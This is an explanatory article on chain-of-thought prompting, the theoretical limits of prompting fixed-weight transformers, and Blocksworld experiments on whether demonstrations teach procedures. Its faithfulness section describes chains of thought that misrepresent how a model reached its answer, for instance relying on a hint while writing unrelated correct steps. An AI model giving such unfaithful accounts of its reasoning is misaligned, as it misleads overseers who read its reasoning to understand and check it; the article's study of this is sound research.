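# Unfaithful chains of thought and the limits of prompting as a way to extend model reasoning

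## What chain-of-thought prompting is and what was claimed for it

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The user either places a few worked examples before the question or adds an instruction such as "let's think step by step". Researchers at Google named the technique in January 2022, and it at least tripled accuracy on some sets of arithmetic word problems. Researchers have disputed ever since whether the early results show that a prompt can teach a model a new procedure, or only that it can bring out what the model learned in training. They also dispute whether the written steps correctly report how the model reached its answer.

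### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run, called a forward pass, yields one token, so an answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred passes. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) stress in *Position* that the only difference between one pass and the next is the token just added.

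The computation is mostly multiplication and addition, and the numbers that stay the same from run to run are the model's weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights in 96 layers. Each forward pass goes through the layers once, in order. During training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The weights don't change after training ends.

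A prompt is input to the model, just like the question. It can completely change the output by changing the numbers that pass through the layers, but a forward pass doesn't change the weights, so the model is the same once the prompt is removed.

The fixed number of layers limits how many operations the network can carry out one after another before it has to produce a token. But once the model has written down a result, that result is part of the input to every later pass, and the network does not have to work it out again.

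Brown and colleagues also supplied some of the vocabulary. They called a prompt with several demonstrations, or solved examples, few-shot (they typically used between 10 and 100) and a prompt with only an instruction zero-shot. They called the whole approach "in-context learning", but in a footnote they declined to say whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training. Later usage was less careful, and *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use the term for cases where the model appears to be learning something new.

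### One problem, three prompts

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its method with an arithmetic problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have now?

The prompt for a direct answer began with one solved problem, about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3. The solution shown was only the final answer, 11. The model also gave only a final answer, 27, which was wrong.

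The few-shot chain-of-thought prompt kept both problems and changed only the solution in the demonstration, which now spelled out that two cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. This time the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The weights were the same in both cases, but this time the model had already written the 3 before it reached the final number, so only one addition remained.

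Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the demonstration. For the apples question, their method uses two prompts. The first is the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model continues with its working. The second repeats the first prompt and the model's working, then adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes. Neither added phrase contains a solved problem or mentions subtraction, so the working comes from the model itself.

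### The claims of 2022

Wei and colleagues wrote eight demonstrations by hand and tried them on several families of models. According to figures that Kojima and colleagues reproduce, the largest model, Google's PaLM with 540 billion weights, improved from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a standard set of mathematical word problems. From results like this, Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting "only provides a lower bound on the capabilities of large language models". They also drew the separate conclusion that models "can learn via a few examples".

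The lower-bound claim is safe, because if a different prompt gets more right answers from the same weights, failure under the old prompt did not show inability. The claim about learning needs stronger evidence, and Wei and colleagues' best evidence for it came from a toy task, joining the last letters of the words in a name. The demonstrations used two-word names, and the test used names of three and four words. Direct prompting failed on the longer names, but with a chain of thought the larger models solved a good share of them, though fewer than at the demonstrated length. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that in the two-word version the demonstrations give the whole solution, so the model only has to repeat the steps with new symbols.

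They also found that, among the models of 2022, only those with around 100 billion weights or more gained from the technique. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. On problems that take a single step, the technique helped very little or lowered performance.

Kojima and colleagues then showed how much a single phrase could do. They measured these accuracies with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step arithmetic problems:

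| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only, direct answer | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight demonstrations, direct answer | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight demonstrations with steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Accuracy on MultiArith depended on the wording of the added phrase. "Let's think" alone reached 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, about the same as with no added phrase. The phrase helped only if it prompted the model to work step by step. Kojima and colleagues concluded that the ability to reason this way had been "hidden inside" the models. A single phrase produced most of the gain in arithmetic, though it fell short of demonstrations with worked steps, and it produced no gain on commonsense questions. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, a later analysis of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, found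 a similar pattern, with strong benefits mainly in mathematics and logic and much smaller ones elsewhere.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought because further training has changed its weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the first version of the model, R1-Zero, generated 16 attempts. A program checked the final answers, by comparing them with the known result in mathematics or by running test cases on code, and gave additional credit for placing the working between the required markers. It gave no credit for the content of the steps. Each attempt then received a score relative to the rest of its group,

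A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is the attempt's own reward. The algorithm adjusted the weights to make the above-average attempts more probable and the below-average ones less so.

Over the whole training run, the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. The instruction around each question stayed the same, so the prompt cannot account for the rise. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, classify generating intermediate steps as a form of "inference-time scaling", which means using more computing power on each answer, and report the largest gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Models of this kind now solve open research problems in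 mathematics. It is therefore still useful to ask how much chain-of-thought prompting contributes to a model's reasoning, but not whether language models can reason at all.

Asking a model to write out steps adds little if it already does so. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, found that reasoning models gained marginally from the request and took 20 to 80% more time. Non-reasoning models improved modestly on average, but their answers varied more. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide for developers, says that telling its reasoning models to think step by step is unnecessary and can sometimes hurt performance. OpenAI's later guide to GPT-5.5 advises against prescribing steps unless the exact path matters.

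### What "beyond what it has learned" can mean

The claim that a chain of thought takes a model beyond what it has learned can mean three things.

- The model may gain room to compute. It answers a question that it could not answer in one forward pass, because it can write down intermediate results and read them back.
- The model may extend a procedure that it already has to new or longer cases. Where the cases are longer, researchers speak of length generalization.
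- The model may acquire a procedure that its weights did not support, so that the prompt does what would otherwise take training.

The apple problem is an example of written steps giving the model room to compute. The model needed a subtraction and an addition, and it did each correctly once it could do them one at a time. The tennis-ball demonstration contains no subtraction, so the model cannot have learned to subtract from the prompt. That ability was already in its weights, and the demonstration only got the model to write its steps down.

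The table above supports the same point with larger numbers. On MultiArith, adding "Let's think step by step" to the bare question raises accuracy by 61 percentage points, though the phrase contains no instruction in arithmetic. Eight demonstrations with steps add another 14 points. Teaching can explain at most those 14 points, and probably not all of them. Kojima and colleagues noticed that a model given only the phrase would sometimes reach the right answer, keep writing and change it to a wrong one, or would merely restate the question. Demonstrations could fix both problems just by showing what a finished solution looks like. Even a large rise in accuracy is therefore evidence that the model needed room to compute or a cue to use what it already had, but not by itself evidence that the model learned anything.

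The content of demonstrations can still matter. When Kojima and colleagues used worked examples from a set of commonsense questions to prompt a model on MultiArith, accuracy was only 27.0%, against 88.2% with examples of the right kind. That gap gives some support to the view that prompts teach the model. But the bare phrase, with no examples, scored 78.7% on the same problems, so the mismatched examples seem to have interfered with an ability the model already had. Those examples also ended in multiple-choice answers, while MultiArith problems require a number. On a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the same examples did nearly as well as the phrase.

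The last-letter task is better evidence, since the model generalized to names longer than any in its prompt. Whether it also acquired a new ability depends on what its weights supported beforehand. Wei and colleagues mention that GPT-3 could already join *first* letters for nine names out of ten without a chain of thought, so the demonstrations may only have specified which letters to take.

To show that a model had acquired an ability from demonstrations, it would have to fail at a task even with room to write out its steps, succeed after seeing demonstrations, and keep succeeding on cases that do not closely resemble them. Even then, the demonstrations might have cued an ability that the model already had and the plain instruction had failed to cue. This is hard to rule out for models whose training data are secret. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024)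 used block-stacking puzzles to test the claim that demonstrations teach the model.

### Faithfulness

Wei and colleagues also claimed that a chain of thought offers "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question. The qualification has held up better than the claim. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which predates chain-of-thought prompting, calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. A chain of thought is therefore faithful if it correctly reports the factors that produced the answer.

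Unlike most explanations, a chain of thought comes before the answer and feeds into it. When Wei and colleagues had the model give its answer before its steps, accuracy fell back to about the level of direct prompting, so the steps contribute something when they come first. But a text can contribute to a result without describing how the result came about, so a useful chain of thought isn't necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random ordinary words when a model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it will make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights go with the right answers, even though the highlights don't show how the model decided.

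A chain of thought can also be faithful but incorrect. Suppose the model had written 23 − 20 = 4, then 4 + 6 = 10, and had answered 10 because of that slip. The chain of thought would be faithful because it shows the mistake that led to the wrong answer. Now suppose the prompt had hinted that the answer was 9, and the model had relied on the hint while writing out the correct subtraction and addition. Every step would be correct, but the chain of thought would misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

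A reader cannot tell from the steps which of these has happened. Wei and colleagues examined 50 chains of thought that led to correct answers and found that 48 were logically and mathematically sound, while the other two reached the right answer by coincidence. This is a good way to check the working but not its faithfulness, since an unfaithful chain of thought can also contain sound working. Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement of an explanation's quality as a test of faithfulness, because people judge plausibility. They also think that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable for any explanation, and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and given inputs.

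Kambhampati and colleagues consider it beyond dispute that intermediate tokens improve performance, but they deny that anyone has good grounds for reading those tokens as the model's thoughts. Settling the question would require measuring faithfulness, which researchers can so far do only indirectly because they cannot observe a model's decision process directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the available tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary across tasks and models.

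## What a prompt can change in a model whose weights are fixed

A language model with fixed weights computes one fixed function of its input, so a prompt can only bring out what that function already does. How much this limits prompting depends on the function. A pocket calculator and a computer both have fixed circuits, but a computer can run programs its designers never imagined. Researchers have proved that prompts work like programs for some networks, and that no prompt is enough for some tasks.

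### A transformer that runs any program

Current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer includes an operation called attention, which is the only way one token can influence another. When the network processes a token, it gives that token and every earlier one a share, and the shares add up to 1. It then averages numbers computed from those tokens in proportion to their shares.

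Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that prompting is Turing-complete. A function is computable if some program could compute it with unlimited time and memory, and their theorem has this form:

*There is a transformer such that, for every computable function, there is a prompt such that, for every input, the transformer computes the function's value from the prompt followed by the input.*

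The proof uses a transformer designed by hand and a small programming language invented for a machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. The language's instructions move along a tape, write a digit, stop, or jump to another instruction depending on the digit at the current position. The prompt is a program in this language, and the weights make the transformer an interpreter for it. The transformer records each step in a chain of thought and reads the record back to work out what is on the tapes. It needs the chain of thought because a transformer that has to answer at once cannot tell whether an arbitrarily long string contains an odd number of 1s. The extra length is modest, since a computation of *t* steps on a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, takes at most on the order of *t* log *t* written steps.

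The theorem establishes that there is a single transformer that can be prompted to compute any of the functions covered. This isn't true of every transformer, since one whose weights are all zero gives the same output whatever the prompt. The theorem therefore implies nothing about any particular pretrained model, and training may or may not produce something like an interpreter. The transformer in the proof also does exact arithmetic, which real models don't, and uses "hardmax" attention, which puts all the attention on the best-matching token (or splits it equally between ties).

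Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved a similar theorem about soft prompts. A soft prompt replaces the tokens of an ordinary, or hard, prompt with vectors, which are lists of numbers that a training algorithm chooses freely and that need not match any token. They round inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves only finitely many functions, and build all of these into one very large transformer. The prompt is then just an index number for the desired function. They also showed that for a single-layer transformer, there are small sets of examples that no prompt, however long, can make it reproduce.

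Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, object that studying custom-built transformers is of little help in understanding the pretrained models people use. They calculate that one published construction would need a prompt of size greater than 10^(10^640) to memorize two short input-output pairs.

### Limits that apply to every transformer

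In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for limits that hold whatever the model's weights. They define a task as a finite list of queries, each with a required answer, and a single prompt must work for the whole list. They measure success by the loss, which is the average over the queries of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model writes exactly the required answer. They consider only prompts of polynomial length, meaning no longer than a constant times some fixed power of the answer length.

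If the answers have a maximum length and no query is the beginning of another, Yu and colleagues can build a transformer that will give any set of answers when given the right prompt. If the answers have no maximum length, then for certain sets of queries, no transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers.

The proof needs only two different queries of the same length whose required answers are very long and differ only in the last token.

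1. There are finitely many prompts up to any given length, and each can make only finitely many sets of answers probable. There are infinitely many possible beginnings, so one can choose a beginning for which every short prompt fails. Any prompt that works must be long.
2. With a long prompt before the query and a long shared beginning after it, the query is a tiny part of the text. Its share of attention shrinks towards zero, and the model's probabilities for the last token become almost the same for both queries.
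3. The two required last tokens are different, so their probabilities can add up to barely more than 1. The prompt can't make both answers likely.

This seems to contradict Qiu and colleagues, whose transformer can compute anything. Yu and colleagues reply that the earlier results concern soft prompts or specially constructed transformers. But their own theorem also covers constructed transformers, so for those the explanation must lie in the other assumptions. Yu and colleagues assume softmax attention, which ordinary language models use and which gives every token some share of the attention. They also assume that position encodings are bounded, so no single token can keep a large share as the text grows. Hardmax attention, by contrast, can put all the attention on one token of the query, however much text surrounds it.

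The two theorems also define success differently. Qiu and colleagues let the transformer write whatever chain of thought it needs and then read off the answer. Yu and colleagues require the model to produce one particular text immediately after the query, so their theorem doesn't directly cover a model that reasons first. It also doesn't give a length at which any real model would fail.

Yu and colleagues also found that if the prompt grows more slowly than the answer, its effect on the average loss per token approaches zero as answers get longer, because the answer's own tokens take up more and more of the attention. A short prompt can steer the opening of a long proof but has little influence on the rest. This limit is weaker than it sounds, since a tiny change per token can add up to a large change in the probability of a whole answer. If the prompt is far longer than the answer, the prompt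 dominates, and queries of the same length with the same last token get nearly the same answer. For at least some transformers, prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems.

They tested this on 90 problems from the AIME competitions of 2023 to 2025. The short prompt was a request for a strict step-by-step proof. The medium prompt was a summary of the problem's own solution, about a tenth as long as the solution. The long prompt contained all 90 summaries. The table shows how many problems each model solved on the first attempt.

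| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short instruction | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Summary of this solution | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| All 90 summaries | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The instruction did not change the number of problems solved, perhaps because these models already write out their steps without being asked. The exact ties are a little odd, though, since sampled answers usually vary from run to run. The medium prompt gives away the main idea of the solution, so its success shows the value of a good hint more than that of a certain length. The long prompt did worse than the single hint but much better than no prompt, so the models were still using the query. They sometimes picked the wrong hint. In one case, a model tried to solve a logarithm problem with a counting method meant for another problem.

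Even where a good prompt exists, it may be hard to find. Yu and colleagues proved that finding the best polynomial-length prompt is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They showed how to convert any 3-SAT problem, a standard type of logic puzzle, into a transformer with a single query, so that a good enough prompt exists only if the puzzle has a solution. The tokens that appear often in the prompt mark the variables that are true. An efficient method for finding the best prompt would therefore solve all such puzzles efficiently. The result concerns the worst case and the best possible prompt, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not extend to practical methods that stop at a prompt no small change would improve.

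### How much information fits in a prompt

Meyer and colleagues showed that the number of new input-output pairs a prompt can reliably get a transformer to reproduce grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. This limit holds for any weights, and for both soft and hard prompts, as long as the numbers in the input stay within a fixed range. Similar prompts then lead to similar outputs, so prompts of a given length can produce only a limited number of distinguishable sets of answers. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of pairs and soon exceeds what prompts of that length can produce.

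They also proved that no prompt, whatever its length, can exceed a certain ceiling. This ceiling grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the vectors that represent tokens, and even BERT-base, a small model from 2018, uses 768. The theorem gives no reason to think that present-day prompts come close to the ceiling.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) point out in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that a vocabulary of *V* tokens allows only *V*ⁿ hard prompts of *n* tokens. A model that always picks the most probable token can therefore produce at most *V*ⁿ different outputs from these prompts.

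Suppose the vocabulary has 2¹⁷ = 131,072 tokens, and someone wants a single prompt that fixes the answers to 1,000,000 yes/no queries. The answers are arbitrary, as if tossed with a coin. There are 2^1,000,000 possible lists of answers, and each prompt produces one list, so a prompt length that can cover every list must satisfy

(2¹⁷)ⁿ ≥ 2^1,000,000, and so n ≥ 1,000,000 / 17 ≈ 58,824.

The prompt must contain at least 58,824 tokens, and even that may not be enough, because each token would have to encode 17 answers and the weights would have to be able to decode them. Writing "yes" or "no" for each query would take a million tokens. A chain of thought can't get around the bound, because the prompt and the query determine both the chain of thought and the answer. Prompts of 50,000 tokens could produce at most about one in 2^150,000 of the possible lists of answers.

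Now suppose the queries are the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 and the prompt is "Answer yes if the number is divisible by 7, otherwise no." This prompt of perhaps twenty tokens also fixes a million answers. That is consistent with the bound, which limits how many lists of answers short prompts can produce, not which ones. Twenty tokens allow at most 2³⁴⁰ prompts, and the divisibility list can be among the lists they produce if the weights supply the ability to divide, since the prompt supplies only the rule. The same prompt would work for ten million numbers, just as a program for the transformer of Qiu and colleagues does not get longer when there are more inputs. Answers chosen by coin toss follow no such rule, so the prompt has to contain the answers themselves.

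Training has to store the same million bits but has far more space. At 16 bits per weight, 62,500 weights would be enough in principle, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Soft prompts also have more room than ordinary prompts, because a vector can take many more values than a token. Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn and got 24,426 different continuations. When they varied a single soft token instead, they got at least 46,812.

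### Selecting a task or teaching one

The divisibility prompt relies on an ability the model already has. Researchers disagree about whether demonstrations can do more than draw on existing abilities. Petrov and colleagues argue that they can't, based on how attention works. They study prefix-tuning, a more powerful method than soft prompting, in which a training algorithm chooses vectors to insert before the input at every layer. Any ordinary prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, and any soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, so an ordinary prompt can't do anything a prefix can't.

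In softmax attention, the share of token *j* is

exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + …),

where *s*ⱼ is a score for how well the token matches what the network is looking for. A prefix adds terms to the sum below the line, which reduces all the other shares by the same factor. If three tokens of the query had shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prefix takes half of the attention, they are left with 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first token still counts twice as much as the second. All the prefix can do is weaken the query's contribution and add a contribution of its own. Training the weights, by contrast, can change the scores and therefore the proportions. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can elicit skills from pretraining and combine them to solve some similar new tasks, but can't teach a task that needs new patterns of attention. They add that the small number of adjustable values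 in a prefix is not the reason, because training the same number of weights can be enough.

The argument about proportions is exact for a single layer whose input stays the same. In a deep network, the prefix alters the numbers for the query's tokens before they reach the second layer, so the scores there can change too. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports experiments in which prefixes performed badly even though they changed attention patterns considerably, and longer prefixes changed them more. Some of that change may just be the attention that the prefix itself receives, but the result still casts doubt on rigid attention as the explanation for poor performance. The transformer of Qiu and colleagues raises a more general difficulty, because its weights never change and yet it can carry out any program it is given. If running programs counts as an existing skill, then an existing skill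 can be enough for an entirely new task.

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) tested the selection view on a problem simple enough that they could calculate the best possible predictions. They trained small networks on sequences of 100 coin flips. Each sequence came from a different coin, whose probability of heads was equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The best strategy is to estimate the coin's bias from the flips so far. After *h* heads in *n* flips, the ideal forecast for heads is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The networks learned to do this. Genewein and colleagues then tried to adapt them to two new situations.

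In one experiment, the coin always had a 0.2 probability of landing heads. A soft prompt of six vectors made the networks' predictions optimal. The best hard prompt of six flips did not, since the forecast is 0.125 after no heads and 0.25 after one, and neither matches 0.2. According to the paper's theory, a long enough hard prompt would also work.

In the other task, each sequence came from one of two equally likely coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. No prompt made the predictions optimal, even when the researchers increased the length of the soft prompt to 25, but retraining all the weights did. The coins weren't unfamiliar, since both biases lay within the range the networks had trained on. Prompting failed because more flips make the network more confident in one particular bias. Three heads and three tails, for example, point to a bias of 0.5, which neither coin has. The task requires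 predictions that treat 0.2 and 0.8 as the only possible biases, and no series of flips produces that. A prompt could select one known task but could not restrict the network to a choice of two.

One result from Genewein and colleagues doesn't fit the view that prompts only select from what a model has learned. They tuned soft prompts for a transformer with random weights, which had learned nothing to select from, and its predictions on the two-coin problem came close to optimal. Its performance fell off quickly on sequences longer than the 50 flips used in tuning. Soft prompts can evidently exploit a network's circuitry in ways that have little to do with tasks it has learned. Hard prompts have much less freedom to do so. Genewein and colleagues also concede that the largest models' training data covers so much that it is hard to say what would count as a substantially new task for them.

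Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tested real language models. They distinguish task recognition, in which the demonstrations only show the model which familiar task to perform, from task learning, in which it picks up a new relation between inputs and labels. They used 16 classification datasets, on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive or negative, and changed the labels in the demonstrations to separate the two:

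- With random labels, the model can see what kind of task it is, but the pairing of reviews and labels is useless. Success must come from recognition.
- With abstract labels, numbers replace words such as "positive", the assignment changes from one test question to the next, and the prompt doesn't describe the task. The model has to work out from the pairs what each number means.

With random labels and eight demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3 model and the smallest of Meta's OPT models, each with 350 million weights, did better than chance, by about 10 and 5 percentage points respectively. Larger models and more demonstrations hardly helped. With abstract labels, small models mostly did worse than with random ones, but accuracy rose steeply with model size and the number of demonstrations. After 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and an OPT model with 66 billion weights did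 as well with abstract labels as with the correct ones. The improvement was smaller on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) later found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with worse performance from demonstrations.

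These experiments rule out the idea that large models ignore how inputs are paired with labels in their demonstrations, but how much the models learn is less clear. A model that learns to label positive reviews 1 and negative ones 0 could probably tell them apart already. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model connects the pattern in the prompt to concepts from pretraining. Their tasks also require only a label as the answer, so the results don't show whether demonstrations can teach a procedure with many steps.

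## Teaching a procedure by example: the Blocksworld experiments

Solving a planning problem takes a series of correct choices, unlike classifying a review, which takes only one. Each action has to be possible when its turn comes, and the last one has to complete the goal. Stechly and colleagues therefore used planning to test whether demonstrations can teach a procedure. They reasoned that a model that learns from worked examples how to stack two or three blocks should also be able to stack twenty, since the method is the same, but the models they tested only partly succeeded.

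Their scores date from 2024 and no longer show what language models can do. Models released since late 2025 have solved Blocksworld problems with more than a hundred blocks. The experiment is still useful because it compares several kinds of demonstration using the same problems and model weights, which shows how much each kind contributed.

### Stacking blocks

Blocksworld is a long-standing test problem in automated planning. Blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks, and a hand can hold one block at a time. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down there, lift it off another block or stack it on another block. It can only move a block that has nothing on top.

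Suppose blocks A, B and C are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A correct plan is to pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A and stack it on B. A model that begins by putting A on B has made a legal but bad move, because B can't move until A comes off. Building the stack from the bottom up avoids this. The same rule works for any height, and a stack of *n* blocks takes 2(*n* − 1) actions, which is 4 for three blocks and 38 for twenty.

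Stechly and colleagues asked models for plans to build stacks of 3 to 20 blocks, with demonstrations that used only 2 or 3. In these "table-to-stack" problems, every block starts on the table and ends up in a single stack. A program checked each plan by carrying out its actions one at a time. It accepted a plan if every action was legal and the plan reached the goal, even if some moves were unnecessary.

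They wrote five chain-of-thought prompts, which run from very general to very specific:

- **Step by step.** The prompt adds "let's think step by step" to the question and contains no demonstrations. It suits any problem at all.
- **Annotated plans.** The prompt explains what makes a plan correct. Its demonstrations give the position of the blocks before each action, the reason the action is legal and the position afterwards. The same format suits any planning problem, with or without blocks.
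- **Universal algorithm.** The demonstrations put every block on the table and then build the required stack from the bottom up. This method solves every Blocksworld problem, although sometimes with more moves than necessary.
- **Stacking.** All the demonstrations are themselves table-to-stack problems, so they contain only the building half of the universal algorithm.
- **Fixed-order stacking.** The blocks also go into the stack in the same fixed sequence every time, and a taller stack just continues the sequence.

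The table shows how many table-to-stack problems two leading models of the time solved, out of 261. It omits fixed-order stacking, which suits only a narrower set of problems.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.8% | 10.0% |
| Step by step | 5.0% | 10.3% |
| Annotated plans | 6.9% | 4.6% |
| Universal algorithm | 51.3% | 37.1% |
| Stacking | 59.3% | 24.5% |

In the arithmetic tests of Kojima and colleagues, "Let's think step by step" produced most of the gain. In Blocksworld, the phrase raised GPT-4's score by about one point, and the right demonstrations raised it by around fifty more, so a lack of room to write was evidently not what held GPT-4 back. The annotated plans hardly helped either, even though they spell out the effect of every action, and Claude 3 Opus did worse with them than with no demonstrations. They explain why a plan is legal but contain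 no general method for finding one.

### How far the demonstrations reached

Stechly and colleagues report that the gains from the better prompts "quickly deteriorate" once the required stack is taller than those in the demonstrations, a decline the averages do not show. They conclude that models do not learn general procedures from demonstrations. In their view, chain-of-thought prompting gives meaningful improvements only when the prompt is "exceedingly specific" to the class of problem, so someone has to put a lot of work into the prompt for each new class.

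The decline is real, but the conclusion about specificity doesn't fit the table well. The universal algorithm works for every arrangement of blocks, yet it raised GPT-4's score from 3.8% to 51.3%. The stacking prompt scored eight points higher, but with 261 problems, that difference is near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce. Claude 3 Opus did almost 13 points better with the more general prompt, a difference less likely to be due to chance. Among the prompts with demonstrations, only those that contained a method for solving Blocksworld worked, and a more specific version of that method was not reliably better.

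The universal prompt's success on table-to-stack problems shows that the demonstrations need not match the test problems closely. One could still defend the original conclusion, because this success doesn't show that the models could have used the whole universal algorithm on arbitrary arrangements. The blocks start on the table, so the model has nothing to take apart and needs only the half of the algorithm that builds stacks, which the stacking prompt also demonstrates.

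The word "quickly" also needs qualification. The demonstrations had at most three blocks, while the problems had up to twenty. GPT-4 averaged 59.3% over that range, so it almost certainly solved a good number of stacks taller than any in its prompt. It extended the procedure to some taller stacks and then failed, which is weaker length generalization than one would expect from someone who had understood the rule.

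It is unclear whether the demonstrations taught GPT-4 anything. It failed when it had room to write out its steps but no demonstrations. With demonstrations it did much better, but the improvement carried over only partly to stacks taller than those in the prompt. Blocksworld is a standard textbook example, so GPT-4's training data probably included solutions, and the demonstrations may only have cued it to start at the bottom, as it had already learned to do. Researchers can rule out this explanation by training small models from scratch on data they control, but not by prompting GPT-4.

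### Coin flips, letters and arithmetic

Stechly and colleagues repeated the test on three tasks from earlier work on chain-of-thought prompting, in versions that can grow to any length. In the coin-flip task, a coin starts heads up, each person in a series flips it or leaves it alone, and the model must work out whether it ends heads up. In the second task, the model joins the last letters of a list of words, which is the task that gave Wei and colleagues their best evidence of learning. In the third, the model evaluates an arithmetic expression with many brackets and one-digit numbers.

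Accuracy on the last-letter and arithmetic problems fell as they grew longer than the demonstrations. Wei and colleagues had already found a clear drop between two-word and four-word names in their own test, so the results on longer lists continue that decline.

Coin flips were a partial exception, as GPT-4's accuracy stayed much higher on long problems. This is probably the easiest of the three procedures to carry out over many steps, because the model has to track only whether the coin is heads or tails and can read the people's actions in order. The answer is also yes or no, so a guess is right about half the time, whereas a guess at a string of twenty letters is almost never right. The result suggests that the amount of information the model has to carry from step to step matters as well as the number of steps.

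Stechly and colleagues also tried demonstrations with incorrect intermediate steps, and these did nearly as well as correct ones. If a model learned a procedure from the steps in its prompt, wrong steps should lead it to learn a wrong procedure, so the result supports the view that demonstrations mainly supply a format and a reminder of the task. The strength of this support depends on what the errors were, which they do not describe. A demonstration that picks a wrong letter from one word still shows that the model should go through the words one by one, while one that went through them in a random order would remove more of the procedure. Other researchers have trained models on traces swapped between problems, which changes the weights as well as the text.

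### Errors that add up

A model could apply the right procedure throughout and still fail more often on longer problems, because each extra action is another chance to make a mistake. If each action is correct with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of getting *n* actions right is *pⁿ*. A model that gets each action right 95% of the time would complete the 4 actions for a three-block stack in 81% of attempts, and the 38 actions for a twenty-block stack in 14%. At 99% per action, the figures are 96% and 68%.

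Stechly and colleagues reject this explanation because of a result from the arithmetic task. They built the expressions so that every intermediate result is a one-digit number, which leaves only 118 different operations for the model to know. (If the numbers and the result all lie between 1 and 9, there are 36 additions, 36 subtractions, 23 multiplications and 23 divisions.) The models got all 118 right when tested on each one separately. Stechly and colleagues argue that errors cannot accumulate if every step is certain to be correct, so the models must fail on long expressions because they don't apply the procedure.

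The test is weaker than it looks, even as a measure of arithmetic. A model that makes a mistake on 2.5% of operations still has about a 5% chance of getting 118 right in a row, yet it would correctly evaluate a 30-operation expression less than half the time.

A more serious problem is that the 118 questions don't test most of the steps in evaluating a long expression. The model can answer "2 × 4" by recalling that the result is 8. But with thirty nested operations, it has to repeatedly find a pair of numbers it can combine, calculate the result, put it in the right place and copy everything else without losing a bracket. If it rewrites the whole expression after each operation, it copies 29 operators the first time, 28 the next, and so on, for a total of 435, along with their numbers and brackets. A model could therefore get every isolated operation right and still often choose the wrong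 pair or make copying errors.

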